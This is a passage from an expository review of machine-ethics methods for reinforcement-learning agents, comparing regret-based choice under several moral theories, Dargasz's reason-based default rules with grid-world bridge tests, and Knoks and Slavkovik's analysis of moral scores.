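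The second condition keeps bad luck from counting as a bad decision. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, but not doing the research and finding nothing, because taking the chance was right.

Each policy's non-acceptability is then the sum of the probabilities, one for each theory, that the policy ends in an outcome regrettable under that theory. A policy is morally acceptable if no other policy has a lower total. In the short version, waiting is regrettable under the utilitarian theory whenever Hal dies, which gives 0.84. Stealing is regrettable under the absolute theory however it turns out, which gives 1, so Hal should wait.

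The people responsible for the system can also rank the theories. If a policy is better than an alternative under a higher-ranked theory, that alternative can't make the policy regrettable under a lower-ranked theory.

Kolker and colleagues then ran a longer version, in which the delivery arrives in 200 minutes and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten-minute step. He has a 20% chance of arrest if he goes to Carla's house. Once he has taken her insulin, she has a 10% chance of dying in each step. He can leave her money, and a large sum is more likely to cover her loss. The researchers replaced the single utilitarian theory with two theories, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's.

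| Version | Theories and their ranking | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Total welfare and no stealing, equal | Wait | 0.84 |
| Short | Total welfare above no stealing | Steal | 0 |
| Short | No stealing above total welfare | Wait | 0 |
| Long | Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Long | Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Long | Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
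| Long | Hal's welfare, Carla's and no stealing, equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Long | Hal's welfare and no stealing without compensation, equal and above Carla's | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

With the theories ranked equally, the ban on stealing keeps Hal at home in the short version but not in the long one. In the short version, choosing to steal means stealing for certain, so the ban contributes 1 to the total. In the long version it adds only 0.237 − 0.109 = 0.128, which matches the chance that Hal survives two steps without insulin and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). He usually dies or is arrested before he can steal anything. It is odd for a theory that condemns any chance of theft to count for less when the theft is less likely to succeed.

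The method also ignores how much worse a regrettable outcome is. Suppose that in the short version, the insulin is needed not by Hal but by ten people who will live or die together. The totals would still be 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so under this method they should wait too.

### The delivery robot under two theories

The same method can be applied to the robot that hears someone collapse in a private garden. Suppose one theory forbids any trespass, and another counts only the good the robot does, measured by the invented evaluative scores from the earlier table. Both theories allow taking the blanket.

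| Policy | Regrettable for trespass | Regrettable for good left undone | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| CALL | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| GATE | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| GARDEN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BLANKET | 1 | 0 | **1** |

PASS, CALL and BLANKET tie, so under this method rolling past the person is no more regrettable than phoning for help. Every policy except BLANKET leaves some good undone. GARDEN comes last because it is regrettable under both theories, although many people would see it as the best compromise.

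When an agent also has a task, Kolker and colleagues break ties by choosing the policy with the lowest cost. If delay is the cost, the robot should roll past. Ranking the theories avoids this result. CALL is the only policy with a total of 0 if the ban on trespass comes first, and BLANKET is the only one if the good done comes first. These verdicts match those for ranked moral values.

The table uses the counting method from Kolker and colleagues' short example. Their printed formula instead counts every objection separately, so an outcome that compares badly with four alternatives counts four times. This gives totals of 5 for PASS, 4 for CALL, 3 for GATE and GARDEN, and 2 for BLANKET, which makes BLANKET the only acceptable policy. But that result depends on how many options the designer lists. Adding three more places on the pavement from which the robot could phone would raise BLANKET's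 total to 5 and leave CALL with the lowest total, 4.

A finite list of policies always contains one with the lowest total, so the method always gives an answer, though policies can tie. The version for agents with a task sets a budget for each policy's expected cost, and must also assume that at least one policy can reach the goal within it. Kolker and colleagues add the budget because they worry that an agent managing a company's investments might otherwise donate to charity until the company is bankrupt, just as a delivery robot that had to earn the most praise would carry bags all day.

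The designer has to supply the probabilities, the theories, their ranking and any budget. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected. They recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny, because they expect its running time and memory use to grow exponentially.

### Reasons that can defeat other reasons

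In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz first criticises moral rewards, including the Barcelona group's. She argues that rewards commit a designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, and philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be expressed in that form. Rewards also settle conflicts implicitly. Whether a robot pushes one person off a bridge to save several others from drowning depends on which expected reward is larger, so the designer doesn't directly control the choice. She similarly criticises Neufeld's rule-based approach, which she thinks commits a designer to duty ethics.

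Her alternative imitates people, who often make good moral decisions without a complete theory by appealing to reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. If someone is drowning, that is a reason to pull them out. Using a logic by the philosopher John Horty, Dargasz writes each reason as a default rule, which leads from a fact to an obligation unless another rule defeats it. Her example is a robot that carries parcels across a narrow bridge:

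- person on the bridge → do not push anyone off
- person in the water → rescue them

At each step, the robot identifies the relevant facts and the rules that apply to them. It then checks which acts would satisfy each obligation. If no act satisfies both, the obligations conflict, and the rule with the higher priority defeats the other. If neither rule has priority, the robot picks one at random.

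If a remaining obligation is a prohibition, the robot can't choose the prohibited acts but can still pursue its delivery with the others. If it is a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separately trained policy controls the robot until the robot has achieved it.

The robot learns its rules and priorities from a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a program. When the robot fails to meet an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the reason for it. The robot adds the rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it just acted on.

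On this account, an agent's conduct is morally justifiable if it always meets the obligations that follow from sound reasons and priorities; it doesn't have to maximise a score. The robot can always reach a decision as long as each obligation, taken alone, leaves at least one act open. The designer has to supply the judge, training for each kind of obligation, and a way to recognise the relevant facts.

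Suppose the delivery robot has rules against entering private land and taking other people's property, and a rule to give first aid to anyone injured. If the judge ranks first aid above staying off private land, the robot follows GARDEN. It leaves the blanket on the porch, because the rule against taking property still applies and first aid is possible without the blanket. No ranking of property, beneficence and achievement gave this result.

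If neither first aid nor staying off private land has priority, a robot that chooses between them at random will probably end up trespassing. At the gate, it in effect tosses a coin. If the toss comes out against trespassing, the robot continues its delivery. One step later, it can turn back along the pavement without trespassing, so the two obligations no longer conflict, and it returns to the gate and tosses again. After five tosses, the probability that it has entered the garden is about 97%. Kolker and colleagues exclude policies that choose at random, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

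### Tests on the bridge

Dargasz built her robot and trained it in a small grid world. It learned from its judge to prioritize rescuing people over not pushing them. She also trained an agent with the Barcelona group's method, using a weighted sum of rewards for deliveries, rescues and pushes. Each agent then played 1,000 test rounds.

| Agent | Rounds with a delivery | Rounds with someone in the water | Rounds with a successful rescue | People pushed off the bridge |
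|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Weighted sum | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |

Both agents rescued everyone who fell in, so the difference in the number of rescues means little. The reason-based robot often ended the round by making its delivery before anyone fell. The other agent had learned where people would fall and waited there.

The difference in pushes matters more. The reason-based robot pushed someone in 44 rounds, the same number in which it detected a conflict. It treated rescue as more urgent and took the fastest route. The other agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time, so it satisfied both obligations. Dargasz defends her robot's priority by assuming that the judge doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone off. This is a fair defence of the judge,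 but the robot could still have avoided the pushes by waiting.

In a second test, she started every round with the two obligations in conflict and randomized the results of a collision and the time before drowning. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone in 456 of 1,000 rounds and completed the rescue in 761. With a 30% chance, it pushed someone in 450 rounds and completed the rescue in 413. The robot acted on the same priority in both cases, but in the second it pushed more people than it saved. Dargasz grants that this result may provoke objections to the priority, and says it is unclear when a change in probabilities should change the priority.

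The reason-based agent was easier to adapt. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell into the water, both agents initially failed most rescues. She had to retrain only the reason-based agent's rescue component. For the other agent, she had to calculate a new ethical weight, 2.2 instead of 1.95, and retrain the whole policy.

Priorities determine which obligation the reason-based robot should meet, but the robot still learns from rewards how to meet it. This caused some disagreement with the judge, who expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it. The robot received a penalty only for pushing someone, so it learned to drive onto the bridge and stop short of a collision.

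### What a moral score can mean

Knoks and Slavkovik use metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that moral theories share, to examine when an agent's behaviour counts as moral at all. Their answer requires a reward function for morality that is separate from the one for the agent's task. A policy is then moral if it is morally best, right or fitting by the standard of that function. The paper is conceptual and offers no rule for choosing a policy, no theorem and no experiment.

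On this basis they criticise work by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, who taught a Pac-Man agent to avoid eating ghosts by learning rewards from examples of good behaviour. The learned rewards mix game points with moral penalties, so there is no separate standard for judging whether the agent's behaviour is moral.

They think more highly of the Barcelona group's ranked moral values, where each value has its own reward, but they object to keeping the same ranking in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also argue that the agent's own task is a matter of self-interest rather than morality, so an agent that ranks its task above any moral value will sometimes choose a less moral policy because it serves the task better.

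Their analysis also changes how to read the normative score. Because rightness has no degrees, a graded reward can express only that an act is good or bad in some respect, or that there is a reason for or against it. Both of the delivery robot's moral scores are therefore what Knoks and Slavkovik call contributory, meaning that they count towards a final verdict, such as "permissible", without settling it. A finite model with a single moral reward function always has a best policy, but when two such functions conflict, the designer needs a further rule to reach a verdict, and the paper does not provide one.

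A contributory reason also remains after something else outweighs it. Someone who saves the child still has reason to apologise to the friend, and a robot that enters the garden would have reason to tell the owner. In Dargasz's system, a defeated rule produces no obligation, so a designer would have to add a separate rule about apologising.

### Priorities and credences as weights

One can object that these approaches bring weights back under another name. The objection is strongest against methods that use credences, or degrees of belief in each moral theory. The simplest such method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds the results.

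Suppose the theory that forbids trespass subtracts 1 point for each trespass, and the other theory counts the good done. The delivery robot should phone from the pavement if the credence in the first theory is above about 71%, and otherwise follow BLANKET. If the first theory subtracted 10 points per trespass, the threshold would fall to 20%. These numbers are invented, but no fact about the garden would determine the right ones.

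Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a deliberately odd example by David Abel and colleagues that shows the same problem. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing three people earns 3 points if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask which is right, and asking first has the highest expected reward. But if it couldn't ask, considered both possibilities equally likely and earned nothing for the wrong act, killing would have an expected reward of 1.5 and baking only 0.5, because the theory that favors killing uses larger numbers.

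Kolker and colleagues describe a method by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman that uses credences but gives each theory a limited budget of votes at each step. Kolker's group instead ranks the theories, without using credences. The ranking removes the exchange rate between theories of different rank, but theories of equal rank still have one, because a regrettable outcome counts the same under each.

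Dargasz argues for priorities because they are explicit. A judge can see which reason the robot put first and correct that choice, whereas the trade-offs in a reward function are hard to see. Her robot's rescue reward also doesn't have to be weighed against a penalty for pushing, because the order of the rules determines which takes precedence. But the priority still acts like a very large weight, as the test with a 30% chance of drowning showed.

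Her priorities are also fixed across situations, so Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to the Barcelona group's ranking applies to them too. Corrections could even make the robot's decisions worse, because feedback in her procedure adds priorities but never removes any. Suppose the judge ranks first aid above staying off private land in the garden case, but ranks staying off first when the injury is a grazed knee. Each rule then has priority over the other, so when they conflict they defeat each other, and the robot, left with neither obligation, would roll past the person in the garden.

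One version of Horty's logic, in which priorities themselves depend on reasons, could prevent this. First aid could then take priority over the ban on trespass when a life is in danger, but not when someone has a grazed knee. Dargasz's robot uses fixed priorities. With the more flexible version, the judge would also have to teach the robot which facts change the order of priorities.
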